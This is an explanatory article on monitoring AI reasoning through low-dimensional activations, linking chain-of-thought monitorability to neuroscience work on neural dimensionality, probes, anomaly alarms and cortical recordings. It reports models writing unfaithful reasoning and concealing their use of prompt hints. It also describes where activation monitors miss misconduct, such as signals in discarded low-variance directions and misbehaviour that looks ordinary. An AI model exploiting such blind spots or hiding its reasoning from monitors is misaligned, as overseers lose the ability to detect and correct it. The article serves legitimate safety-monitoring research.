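# Monitoring AI reasoning through low-dimensional activity: evidence from cortex and from language models

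## What it means to monitor reasoning through a few dimensions

Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use a second model to read that text and flag reasoning that looks mistaken, deceptive or dangerous. A low-dimensional monitor would instead read the numbers the network computes to produce each word, and track only a handful of coordinated patterns in them. The idea comes from systems neuroscience, the study of how large groups of neurons work together, where researchers often find that a few patterns account for most of the activity of hundreds of recorded neurons.

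Researchers are interested in such monitors because a model's written reasoning does not always match what it computes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the chain of thought as a learned representation whose contents depend on training pressures. For example, training that rewards brevity can remove details a monitor needs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds unfaithful reasoning even in the most advanced public models, though more powerful models do better in internal evaluations. Models sometimes follow a misleading hint in the prompt without disclosing this in their reasoning or their answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recommends monitors that read activations for these cases.

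*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that the text is still informative when hiding its reasoning would take a model extra work. The finding covers only models that write openly, not in a hidden code.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares two ideal monitors, one given the prompt and the written reasoning, the other also given the activations. The second can never do worse, and its advantage depends on how much information the activations add about the property of concern. By the same logic, a monitor confined to a few dimensions can never beat an ideal monitor of the whole network. The practical reason to accept this restriction is that real monitors learn from limited examples, and a classifier given thousands of numbers per word has many more ways to fit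 accidental patterns in its training data.

### States, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation or hidden state. In Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries and the model has 32 layers, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 hidden states. Each state is a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one per entry.

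The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update as a sum:

state after the layer = state before it + attention's contribution + the MLP's contribution

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network, transforms each position separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, the state usually remains similar from one layer to the next, so we can think of the successive states as points along a path.

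There are two such paths because either the layers or the token sequence can be treated as time. Along the first path, a single token's state changes from layer to layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treat the residual stream as a system that evolves over the layers and find its activations highly correlated from each layer to the next. The second path runs from token to token. Each new token passes through all the layers again, and attention gives it access to the positions before it. The layer path always has the same number of steps, while the token path gets longer as the model reasons. If a model works out a subtotal and uses it three sentences later, it does so along the token path.

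Activity in cortex unfolds only over time, and roughly the same circuit acts at each moment. Activity in a transformer unfolds both across tokens and across layers. In a standard transformer each layer has its own weights, so the rule that updates the state changes from layer to layer. A "trajectory" in a paper on language models can therefore run across either tokens or layers, and a finding about one kind need not hold for the other.

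### Three notions of dimension

A subspace is a flat set of directions within activation space, such as a plane through a space of thousands of dimensions. A manifold is the set of states that a network or a neural population actually occupies, and it may curve. Papers often use the two words interchangeably. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), a review of research on neural populations, reserves "manifold" for structure that reappears across sessions, animals or splits of the data, has a shape that flat projections miss, and has been shown to constrain the activity. By that standard, a single analysis with a linear method finds only a subspace.

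"Dimension" needs the same care. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, separate three meanings, which a circle makes plain. Draw the circle on a flat plane inside the 4,096-axis space of Llama-3-8B:

- The ambient dimension is 4,096, the number of axes available. For a brain recording it is the number of recorded neurons.
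- The embedding dimension is two, because a plane is the smallest flat space that contains the circle.
- The intrinsic dimension is one, because a single angle locates any point on it.

If we bend the circle into the rim of a saddle, one angle still locates every point, but the rim no longer fits in a plane, so its embedding dimension rises to three.

The bend affects what a monitor can detect with a linear probe, a small classifier that draws one flat boundary. The probe can only split a flat circle into two arcs, so it can't separate worrying states from the rest if they sit on two opposite arcs. On the saddle-shaped rim, those two arcs are higher than the others, and one flat boundary can separate them. So the intrinsic dimension concerns how many variables the activity encodes, and the embedding dimension affects what a simple classifier can read from it.

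Real recordings show the same gap. Grid cells help rats keep track of where they are, and their activity lies on a doughnut-shaped surface that has two intrinsic dimensions but spans roughly six embedding dimensions. Perich (2026) uses this case in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* to warn against treating any one number as the dimension of neural activity.

Researchers usually measure embedding dimension with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average state from every state, computes how each pair of axes varies together, and uses the results to find a new set of perpendicular directions. The data vary most along the first direction, and each later direction captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. Keeping the first ten directions gives a ten-dimensional subspace and ten coordinates for each state. Jazayeri and Ostojic note that a common convention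 is to count the directions needed to reach 80% of the total variance.

However, a component that explains much of the variance is not necessarily relevant to the task. Bayones and colleagues point out that in cortical recordings, the leading component can reflect little more than the progress of the trial, while smaller components carry the variables the task depends on.

The participation ratio avoids a fixed cut-off. With λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the variances along the principal components, it is

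PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Suppose the variances are 8, 1 and 1. Their sum is 10, and the square of that sum is 100. The sum of their squares is 64 + 1 + 1 = 66. The ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5. Three equal variances would give 3, and a single nonzero variance would give 1, so the ratio acts as a count of dimensions that can take fractional values. For the same data, the 80% convention gives one dimension, and counting the nonzero variances gives three.

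The measured participation ratio is also too low when data are scarce. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show that, under simplifying assumptions, the reciprocal of the measured value is about 1/P + 1/Q + 1/D, where P is the number of inputs, Q the number of recorded neurons and D the true value. With 100 inputs, 100 neurons and a true value of 100, the measured value is about 33. They derive a corrected estimator, but many published figures come from the uncorrected formula. Researchers studying cortex have to sample both neurons and stimuli, whereas those studying a language model can read every unit and have to sample only the inputs, which removes one of the two sources of error.

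PCA and the participation ratio both assign a circle two dimensions, although its intrinsic dimension is one. Nearest-neighbour estimators can recover the intrinsic dimension because they use only small patches of the data, where a curve is almost straight. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of these, TwoNN, which uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The more dimensions the data has, the closer the ratio of these distances tends to be to one, because there is more room just beyond the first neighbour for the second to fall in. By the paper's formula, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is one in two on a line, one in four on a plane, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. TwoNN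 computes the ratio at every point and finds the dimension that best fits all the ratios.

The method estimated 2.01 dimensions for a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. However, noise can inflate the estimate. Facco and colleagues added slight random scatter in 20 further directions to a flat sheet. The estimate settled at two when the points were sparse, but climbed when they were dense because the nearest neighbours then differed mostly by scatter. They advise thinning the data and looking for a range over which the estimate holds steady.

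### Three monitor designs

One way to monitor reasoning through a few dimensions is to choose a subspace and train a classifier on the coordinates of labelled hidden states within it. *H-Probes* (2026) uses this method to read tree-like structure, not misbehaviour, from the hidden states of reasoning models. In the study's preferred setting, PCA reduces each state to ten components, and a learned projection then maps these into five dimensions. Keeping more components, up to fifty, made the probe more accurate but made interventions on the same subspace less targeted.

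Monitoring only a few dimensions is appealing because the probe has fewer parameters to fit. A linear probe on ten coordinates has eleven, while one on a full Llama-3-8B state has 4,097. But this approach assumes that the property of concern shows up in the directions the designer kept. If the designer keeps the ten principal components with the most variance and the signal lies along the three-hundredth, no amount of training will recover it. Directions can also be chosen by criteria other than variance. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) searches for directions that suffice to preserve a model's performance on syllogisms.

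A designer can build an alarm for unusual states without any examples of misbehaviour. The designer records activations during ordinary use, models the region they occupy, and sets the alarm to flag any state far outside it. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by its usual spread. A one-unit shift is therefore much more unusual along a direction that normally varies by a tenth of a unit than along one that normally varies by three units.

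That scaling exposes a problem for low-dimensional versions. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the distance to changes between layers, finds the most informative anomalies in low-variance dimensions, which PCA discards first. An alarm built on a PCA subspace would therefore benefit from measuring a state's distance from the subspace as well as its position within it.

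Such an alarm also depends on misconduct looking unusual. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added a Mahalanobis alarm and a check for surprising text to a guard model, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content. The share of misaligned cases caught rose by seven percentage points on average. But on some test sets, including insecure code and deception in function calls, every method caught less than 20% of cases. The Mahalanobis alarm helped most where the activations looked unusual, so it may well miss misconduct that resembles ordinary work.

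The remaining design follows the path of the hidden states across layers, tokens or both, rather than reading a single state. *TrajGuard* (2026) combines this with the other two ideas. To stop jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training), it models benign and malicious regions inside a PCA subspace and tracks the hidden states against them as the model generates text. Other methods that follow the path keep only the change from one layer to the next. Subtracting one layer's state from the next cancels whatever stays constant, such as the wording of the input, which a probe might otherwise use as a shortcut.

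Tracking only how a model's activations change from layer to layer discards their location, which can be useful. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026) measures this tradeoff with detectors that pick the correct answer to science questions from a model's activations as it reads each candidate. A linear probe on one mid-network state chose correctly on 68.6% of the questions, compared with 62.2% for a detector that used layer-to-layer changes. But the single state also carried more information about the answer's wording, a kind of cue that fails on a new benchmark. The study's own detector combines the changes with a coarse version of the location. Every method that reads the path of activations assumes that sound and unsound reasoning follow different paths, and that the difference is similar across problems of different content and length.

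### Where the proposal comes from

Cognitive neuroscientists have long explained behaviour in two ways. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains it through particular neurons and their connections. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it through movement within and between spaces of population activity. The Hopfieldian view gained ground from the early 2000s when, according to Perich, researchers analysing dozens to hundreds of neurons at once found that surprisingly few components explained most of the activity.

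Researchers had already used the same tools on artificial networks. Barez and colleagues report that in 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network and tracked how those states changed as the network processed a sentence word by word. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the link to chains of thought explicit in *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View*. They compared hidden states for prompts with and without a cue such as "let's think step by step", derived low-dimensional spaces from the differences, and used those spaces to locate errors in the written reasoning.

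*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, evaluates several ways neuroscience could make AI safer. One is to apply its methods to interpretability, especially those that AI researchers have seldom tried, such as dynamical systems analysis. Mineault and colleagues are fairly cautious about the prospects. Much of the neuroscience toolkit was developed to handle noisy, partial recordings, a problem AI researchers do not have, and some of its most powerful methods suit recurrent systems better than transformers. They also acknowledge that interpretability researchers may already have learned many of the useful lessons.

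Whether a low-dimensional monitor would work depends on three factual questions. The first is whether activity is low-dimensional while a model reasons, and by which measure. Low dimensionality alone would not be enough, since *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports compact activity in both robust and brittle reasoning. The second is whether the reasoning depends on those dimensions, so that changing them changes the conclusion. A probe can succeed by detecting a mere correlate of the reasoning, but then the model could continue to reason badly after the signal disappears. The third is whether the dimensions stay the same when the task, the wording or the model changes.

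## Theory: why activity in brains and transformers might be low-dimensional

A few patterns may dominate a recording because the animal or the model was doing something simple, in which case more varied work would bring out more patterns. Or the wiring may allow only a few patterns, whatever the task. A monitor built on those patterns is much more likely to keep working in the second case, because people give a deployed language model far more varied work than any test set contains. Bayones and colleagues point out that the two causes can also operate together. There are, however, good theoretical reasons to expect high-dimensional activity in both brains and transformers.

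### Simple tasks

*A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) proves an upper limit on the dimension of neural activity. The limit depends on the task and on how smoothly activity changes, but not on the size of the brain area.

In a toy example, a monkey reaches for a target for 600 milliseconds. Experimenters average each neuron's firing over many repetitions, and the averages trace a path through a space with one axis per neuron. The path cannot turn arbitrarily fast because the population's activity pattern takes some time, called the correlation time, to change appreciably. If the correlation time is 150 milliseconds, the path can extend in about 600/150 = 4 directions during the reach.

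The direction of the reach works the same way. Neurons in motor cortex respond to a range of directions, so the activity for a reach at 10 degrees resembles the activity for one at 20. If the pattern changes appreciably only every 90 degrees, a full circle allows 360/90 = 4 directions. The total is largest when the changes over time and over angle are independent, which gives 4 × 4 = 16. Gao and colleagues call the general version neural task complexity:

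complexity = C × (L₁/λ₁) × (L₂/λ₂) × … × (L_K/λ_K)

Each L is the range of one task parameter, each λ is the distance over which activity stays correlated along it, and C is a constant. For time and angle together, C is 2/π, which lowers the 16 to about 10. The theorem is that the participation ratio can exceed neither this complexity nor the number of recorded neurons. In the toy case, a recording of a million similar neurons would still have at most about ten dimensions.

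Gao and colleagues tested the theorem on recordings from two monkeys that reached in eight directions. For one monkey, they recorded 109 neurons, calculated a complexity of 10.5 and measured 7.1 dimensions. For the other, they recorded 42 neurons, calculated a complexity of 8.6 and measured 4.6 dimensions. Discarding half or more of the neurons barely changed the dimension. They concluded that the activity was about as high-dimensional as the task and its own smoothness allowed. This conclusion fits the second monkey less well, since its activity used little more than half of the available dimensions.

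So a low dimension is weak evidence about the circuit. Gao and colleagues argue that we can infer that the circuit further constrains the activity only when the dimension is far below both the neuron count and the task complexity. They describe a theoretical example, a fast circuit that amplifies a few directions and damps the rest, which keeps its dimension far below the bound. But the bound takes the smoothness of activity as given, and sluggish wiring could cause that smoothness. The bound also applies to averages over many trials, whereas a monitor has to work from a single run.

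A related theorem limits the intrinsic dimension. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, show that if the inputs to a network vary in m ways, its states lie on a manifold of at most m + 1 dimensions, where the extra dimension is time. Here m is the number of ways the whole input can vary over time, not the number of channels that carry it. It is 1 for a typical timing task and 2 for typical working-memory and decision tasks. It is infinite for Morse code, even though the code uses a single channel, because there is no limit to the number of ways a message can vary.

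This second limit does not fix the embedding dimension, because a manifold can curve. The choice of method therefore matters more as tasks become more complex. In *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022) compared linear and nonlinear methods on several recordings. The methods often gave similar results, but nonlinear ones tended to find fewer dimensions where the behaviour was more complex.

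### Low-rank wiring

In a recurrent network, units send signals back to one another, so the activity at one moment helps produce the activity at the next. A standard model is

dx/dt = −x + Wφ(x) + Bu

Here x lists the input to each of the N units, φ converts those inputs into firing rates, W holds the strength of every connection, and u holds d external signals, which enter along the columns of B. The term −x is a leak that makes activity fade without other input.

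The wiring matrix W has low rank when it equals UVᵀ, where U and V have N rows but only r columns. Vᵀ computes r weighted sums of the firing rates, and U turns each sum into a fixed pattern across all the units. With 1,000 units and a rank of two, W has a million entries, but 4,000 numbers determine them, and the feedback is always a mixture of the same two patterns.

Feedback moves the state only along the columns of U, external signals move it only along the columns of B, and the leak shrinks the existing state. If the network starts at rest, its state therefore stays in a subspace of at most r + d dimensions. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) analyzes the simplest case, a rank-one linear network with one input, whose state stays in a plane.

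If an experimenter pushes the state out of the subspace, the leak shrinks the displacement to e⁻³, or about 5%, of its original size after three time constants. But the push can still have a lasting effect, because the directions that Vᵀ reads from need not lie in the subspace. A push along one of them changes the weighted sums, and the feedback then alters the activity inside the subspace. A monitor that measures only activity in the subspace would detect this change but not the push that caused it.

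Cortical wiring is less regular than this, so Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, added random connections to the low-rank ones. In a simulation of 3,500 units with a rank of one and a single input, the two leading principal components still lay in the predicted plane. The random connections added activity in all the other directions, and stronger random connections added more. When they were much stronger than the low-rank part, they produced high-dimensional chaos. A rank of only two was enough for decisions in which the context determines which evidence counts.

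Training can produce such wiring. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues found in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* that low-rank matrices describe how connections change when recurrent networks learn neuroscience tasks. Those tasks were low-dimensional, though, so the low rank may reflect the simplicity of the training. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a 2025 review of movement research by Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, treats it as likely, but not established, that the brain's circuitry limits the dimensionality of its activity.

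Low-dimensional activity does not prove that the wiring has low rank. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained networks to find a reward on a virtual track by estimating their location from their own movement. Two principal components of the activity tracked location, and holding them at the values for a different place changed where the network stopped. They then split the wiring into rank-one pieces and rebuilt it, starting with the strongest. At familiar speeds, five pieces were enough to collect more than 75% of the rewards, but collecting more than 99% required at least 224. Stopping accurately at unfamiliar speeds required more than 128.

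The weaker pieces corrected small errors in the network's estimate of its location. Holding the sixth principal component of the activity fixed cut performance by 93% on trials without a cue marking the reward, even though that component carried only 4.1% of the variance. A monitor of the two leading components would have tracked the network's location estimate well but missed much of what kept that estimate accurate on new inputs.

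### Reasons to expect many dimensions

Many neurons in higher cortical areas have mixed selectivity, meaning their firing depends on nonlinear combinations of task variables. Suppose an animal has to respond to a light and a tone, each either on or off. If one neuron responds only to the light and another only to the tone, their activity places the four combinations at the corners of a square. A simple readout that draws one flat boundary can pick out "light on", but not "exactly one signal on", because those two corners are diagonally opposite. A third neuron that fires only when both signals are on lifts one corner out of the plane, so a flat boundary can separate "exactly one signal on" from the other combinations.

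Two on-or-off variables have four combinations, which can be sorted into two groups in 16 ways. A flat boundary can produce 14 of these sortings if the combinations are laid out in a plane, and all 16 if they span three dimensions. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. For ten variables, neurons that each respond to only one would span ten dimensions, whereas neurons that respond to combinations of variables (mixed selectivity) could span up to 1,023. This flexibility would help a brain that needs to learn new rules quickly. Posani, Wang and colleagues examined more than 14,000 units across 43 cortical regions and found high-dimensional codes (*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*).

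Another argument, called superposition, comes from artificial networks. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". In the usual model, each feature has its own direction, and the hidden state is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular.

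Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, reading along either feature's direction gives 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1. The error is tolerable as long as few features are active at once, so a layer with thousands of dimensions could represent millions of concepts.

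We can't infer the number of features from the number of dimensions, since the plane in this example has two dimensions and five features. A network with many features also benefits from spreading them over all its dimensions, because crowding increases interference. The typical overlap between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/√d, which is about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.32 in ten. Projecting states onto ten arbitrary dimensions would therefore make features much harder to tell apart, although choosing the dimensions for one particular feature could avoid some of this.

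The type of readout also affects how much of a feature can be recovered. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two rarely active features that share one dimension. A linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. A readout that also sets negative values to zero recovers almost all of the variance as the features become rarer. A linear probe may therefore miss a feature that the network's own nonlinear layers can use.

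It is less certain how far this describes large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that small artificial networks show superposition in at least some situations. But Shi and colleagues stress that the true features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them.

### What carries over to transformers

The argument from simple tasks is the easiest to apply to transformers. One pass through a transformer's layers computes a fixed function of the text. Pellegrino and Chadwick observe that the activity of hidden units in an ordinary feedforward network stays on the same manifold as the network's inputs. By analogy, if a study uses one arithmetic template and changes only two numbers in it, the states at the last token form a two-parameter family, however wide the model is. The number of prompts also limits the measured dimension, since fifty prompts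 with one state each cannot yield more than fifty dimensions. A low dimension measured on a narrow benchmark may therefore be due more to the benchmark than to the model.

The argument from low-rank wiring applies poorly to transformers. A forward pass has no recurrent connections, and each layer has its own weights, so each layer can write in new directions. In Llama-3-8B, one attention head can write in at most 128 directions, but the 32 heads in a layer can together write in all 4,096. The limit of r + d dimensions is also much less restrictive for Llama-3-8B, which has a separate input vector for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, than for a laboratory task with two to four input channels.

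Transformers also lack the leak, so a displacement outside the usual subspace stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, and it may affect the output.

When a transformer generates text, it takes each token it generates as input for the next step. This loop is the closest a transformer comes to recurrence, but it carries only the token and omits most of the detail in the hidden state. Attention also carries information from earlier positions to later ones.

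A model writes a chain of thought one token at a time, but each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences. Theory therefore sets no low limit on the dimension of activity during long reasoning. If such a limit exists, it comes from regularities the model has learned, which researchers can find only by measurement.

Both arguments for high dimension apply to transformers. A transformer chooses the next token by applying a linear readout to its final state, so it benefits from states that a flat boundary can separate in many ways. The other argument relies on superposition, which was originally proposed as a theory of artificial networks.

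### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers vary the task, record more units or disturb the activity. In language models, researchers test the predictions about varying the task by widening the range of prompts. Brain–computer interface experiments that require animals to produce unusual activity provide evidence about the effects of disturbing activity. The simple-task and low-rank explanations both predict that dimension levels off as researchers record more units. Manley, Demas and colleagues report in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* that dimension keeps rising, which is hard to reconcile with either explanation unless the recorded activity reflected much more than a simple task.

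| Explanation | As tasks grow more varied | As researchers record more units | When activity moves outside the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task | Dimension rises with task complexity | Levels off at or below the task complexity | No firm prediction: the task may never have called for those states |
| Low-rank wiring | Levels off near the rank plus the number of inputs | Levels off at the same value | The displacement fades, with lasting effects only if the wiring reads from that direction |
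| Mixed selectivity | Rises with the number of distinct conditions | Rises until it nears the number of conditions | Readouts of some combinations change |
| Superposition | Rises towards the layer's full width as more features come into use | Keeps rising on varied inputs, up to the full width | Other features appear active, and the output may change |

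## Recordings from cortex: how many dimensions the activity uses

Published estimates of how many dimensions cortical activity uses range from two to numbers that keep rising as researchers record more neurons. The low estimates come mainly from studies of trained movements, simple decisions and navigation, while the high ones come from studies of natural images, studies of memory for combinations of objects, and recordings of very large populations of neurons.

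### Movement, choice and navigation

In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018) implanted 96-electrode arrays in the hand area of the motor cortex of three macaques. In some sessions the monkeys controlled a cursor by moving the wrist freely, moving it against an elastic load, or pushing without moving it. In others they squeezed a tube, or picked up a ball and dropped it. Each session yielded about 66 units, each the signal of one neuron or a few neighbouring ones. For each task, the first 12 principal components accounted for about 73% of the variance. The researchers chose 12 in advance, and their results held for 8 to 15 components.

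Gallego and colleagues then compared the tasks. Single units behaved quite differently across tasks, with average correlations of 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks. The 12-dimensional subspaces were much more alike, as measured by principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle is found the same way among the directions not yet used. The first three averaged 8, 11 and 15 degrees. In surrogate data that kept the patterns over time but scrambled the relations between neurons, these angles were very rarely below 31, 39 and 45 degrees. But in the example sessions, the last two of the 12 angles were no smaller than the surrogate threshold.

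Activity from one task, projected onto another task's subspace, kept 83% of the variance that its own subspace captured. A task's own subspace captured 73% of the variance in its activity, so a subspace built on a different task captured roughly 61%. This is encouraging for monitors, but all the tasks were skilled movements of the same hand.

Prefrontal cortex is closer to reasoning, because it helps animals follow rules and make plans. In a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues, monkeys watched moving coloured dots and judged either their colour or their motion, depending on a cue. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues describe the activity as spanning a low-dimensional space that encodes the motion, the colour and the monkey's choice. According to Bayones and colleagues, the same neurons can carry both the information the monkey needed and the information it had to ignore, because the two lie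 along different axes or follow different dynamics.

Researchers often find such axes by regression, which models each neuron's firing as a weighted sum of variables they supply. If they supply four variables, they get four axes, whatever else the neurons are doing. Regression is therefore a poor way to count dimensions, though it is a good way to locate a known quantity. The same is true of a linear probe on a language model.

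Separate axes also let the same neurons both prepare and execute a movement. The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* reports that Matthew Kaufman and colleagues found that activity in motor cortex prepares a movement along one set of directions and executes it along a perpendicular set. This would explain how the arm stays still while the same neurons are active in preparation. A monitor of the execution directions alone would miss that preparation. The same essay describes an experiment in which monkeys estimated time intervals. The path of their frontal activity curved more when the interval was more uncertain. This curvature biased the estimate towards the average interval, so the shape of the path mattered as well as the speed along it.

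### The grid-cell torus

Each grid cell in the entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 units in three rats and identified six modules of grid cells. For the 149-cell module they illustrate, they kept the first six principal components. They then reduced these six coordinates to three with UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and found a doughnut shape, or torus.

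An idealised grid pattern explains both numbers. It is the sum of three waves that cross the floor at 60 degrees to one another. The cells in a module share the same three waves but differ in where the waves peak. Describing a wave with an adjustable peak takes two coordinates, a sine and a cosine, so three waves need six dimensions. But the rat's position on the floor determines all six coordinates, and position has only two dimensions, so the states form a two-dimensional surface.

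UMAP pictures can mislead, so Gardner and colleagues also tested the shape with persistent cohomology. This method places a ball around every recorded state, enlarges all the balls together and counts the holes in the merged shape. Small gaps between samples soon close, while real holes last over a wide range of ball sizes. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. The activity of all six modules had these features while the rats foraged in an open box, and again on a track shaped like a wagon wheel.

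The torus persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when the rat was not moving through space. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also reports a torus in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. If the task alone set the dimension of the activity, this one-dimensional running should have produced a one-dimensional path. Grid cells therefore strongly support the view that wiring can hold activity to a few dimensions whatever the animal does.

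The grid cells were also carefully selected. They made up only 8% to 26% of the cells in each recording, and the main analysis left out those that also responded to head direction. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found that rhythmic activity also plays a key role in making the torus appear. No one makes a comparable selection of units in a residual stream before measuring its dimension, so a search for similar structure in a language model would first have to find the relevant directions.

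### Natural images

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2018) released *Recordings of 10,000 neurons in visual cortex*, which contains the responses of about ten thousand mouse neurons to 2,800 natural images. Neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same image, and this random variation would spread across every available dimension. The researchers therefore used cross-validated PCA, which finds components in the responses to one showing of the images and counts only the variance that reappears in a second showing.

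*High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) reports that the variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the thousandth about a thousandth. The Simons Foundation's *Power Law Discovery May Explain Why You Can See the Forest* (2019) describes the activity as neither low-dimensional nor completely uncorrelated.

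The number of dimensions depends heavily on how it is measured. If the variance of the nth component were exactly proportional to 1/n, over 2,800 components, the first ten would hold 34% of the variance. Counting every component would give 2,800 dimensions, and counting only those needed to reach 80% of the variance would give about 510. The participation ratio would be only about 44, because it squares the variances and so gives most of the weight to the largest ones.

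Natural images also follow a power law, because coarse patterns of light and dark vary more than fine detail does. The neural power law persisted after the researchers evened out these differences, so it did not simply come from the images. A mathematical limit may explain it instead. According to a talk abstract from ENS, a university in Paris, if the responses lie in a set of dimension d, their variances must fall at least as fast as a power law with exponent 1 + 2/d. The limit is 1/n² for images that vary in only two ways and approaches 1/n for images that vary in very many ways. If the variances fell more slowly than the limit allows, tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in activity. The researchers showed the mice sets of images with different dimensions and found that the variances fell as slowly as the limit allows.

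*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) disputes the power law, using new statistical tools for noisy data with more neurons than trials. It finds a broken power law in mouse visual cortex, with later components falling off faster than the earlier study suggested, and concludes that the activity has substantially fewer dimensions.

Such a break can greatly change the count. If, for example, the variances followed 1/n for the first ten components and then fell as 1/n², 13 components would be enough to reach 80% of the variance, instead of 510. Whether there is a break depends on the weak components, which are the hardest to separate from noise. Data from other species do not settle this yet. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in macaque visual cortex, but from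 only 166 neurons.

The 2025 analysis also supports monitoring populations of neurons. Compared with single neurons, the leading components encoded visual features far more faithfully, and models of visual cortex predicted them more than 25% better.

### A million neurons

The largest recording gives the strongest evidence for high-dimensional activity. Manley and colleagues imaged one million neurons across mouse cortex nearly simultaneously. Half the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to the animals' behaviour. The rest was spread over further dimensions, and the researchers found more of these as they included more neurons. The activity patterns in these further dimensions were fine-grained, extended across the cortex and had no immediate counterpart in behaviour. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental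 questions* that earlier estimates may have been low because researchers could not record enough neurons.

Other groups disagree that the growth has no limit. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, a study of whole brains rather than cortex alone, finds that dimension stays bounded and attributes the difference from Manley and colleagues' result to method. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* finds that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons. But to estimate the ratio for larger populations, the study has to assume that unrecorded neurons are correlated in the same way as recorded ones. It also cautions that the pattern may not hold for every measure of dimension. The participation ratio gives little weight to a long tail of weak components, so it can level off while the number of reliable components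 continues to rise.

Unrecorded neurons have no equivalent in a language model, but researchers there still have to decide whether a long tail of weak components matters.

### Memory and mistakes

In another experiment, researchers recorded 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four objects and then one of the remaining three. After a delay, it had to either recognise the sequence or pick out the two objects in order. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions.

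The researchers measured dimension by counting the ways a linear classifier could use the activity to sort 24 conditions into two groups. There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible sortings, and if the classifier can perform N of them, the dimension is about log₂ N. As the researchers added neurons to the analysis, including artificial ones they made by relabelling the objects in recorded responses, the dimension rose to the maximum of 24. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task gave fewer than eight dimensions.

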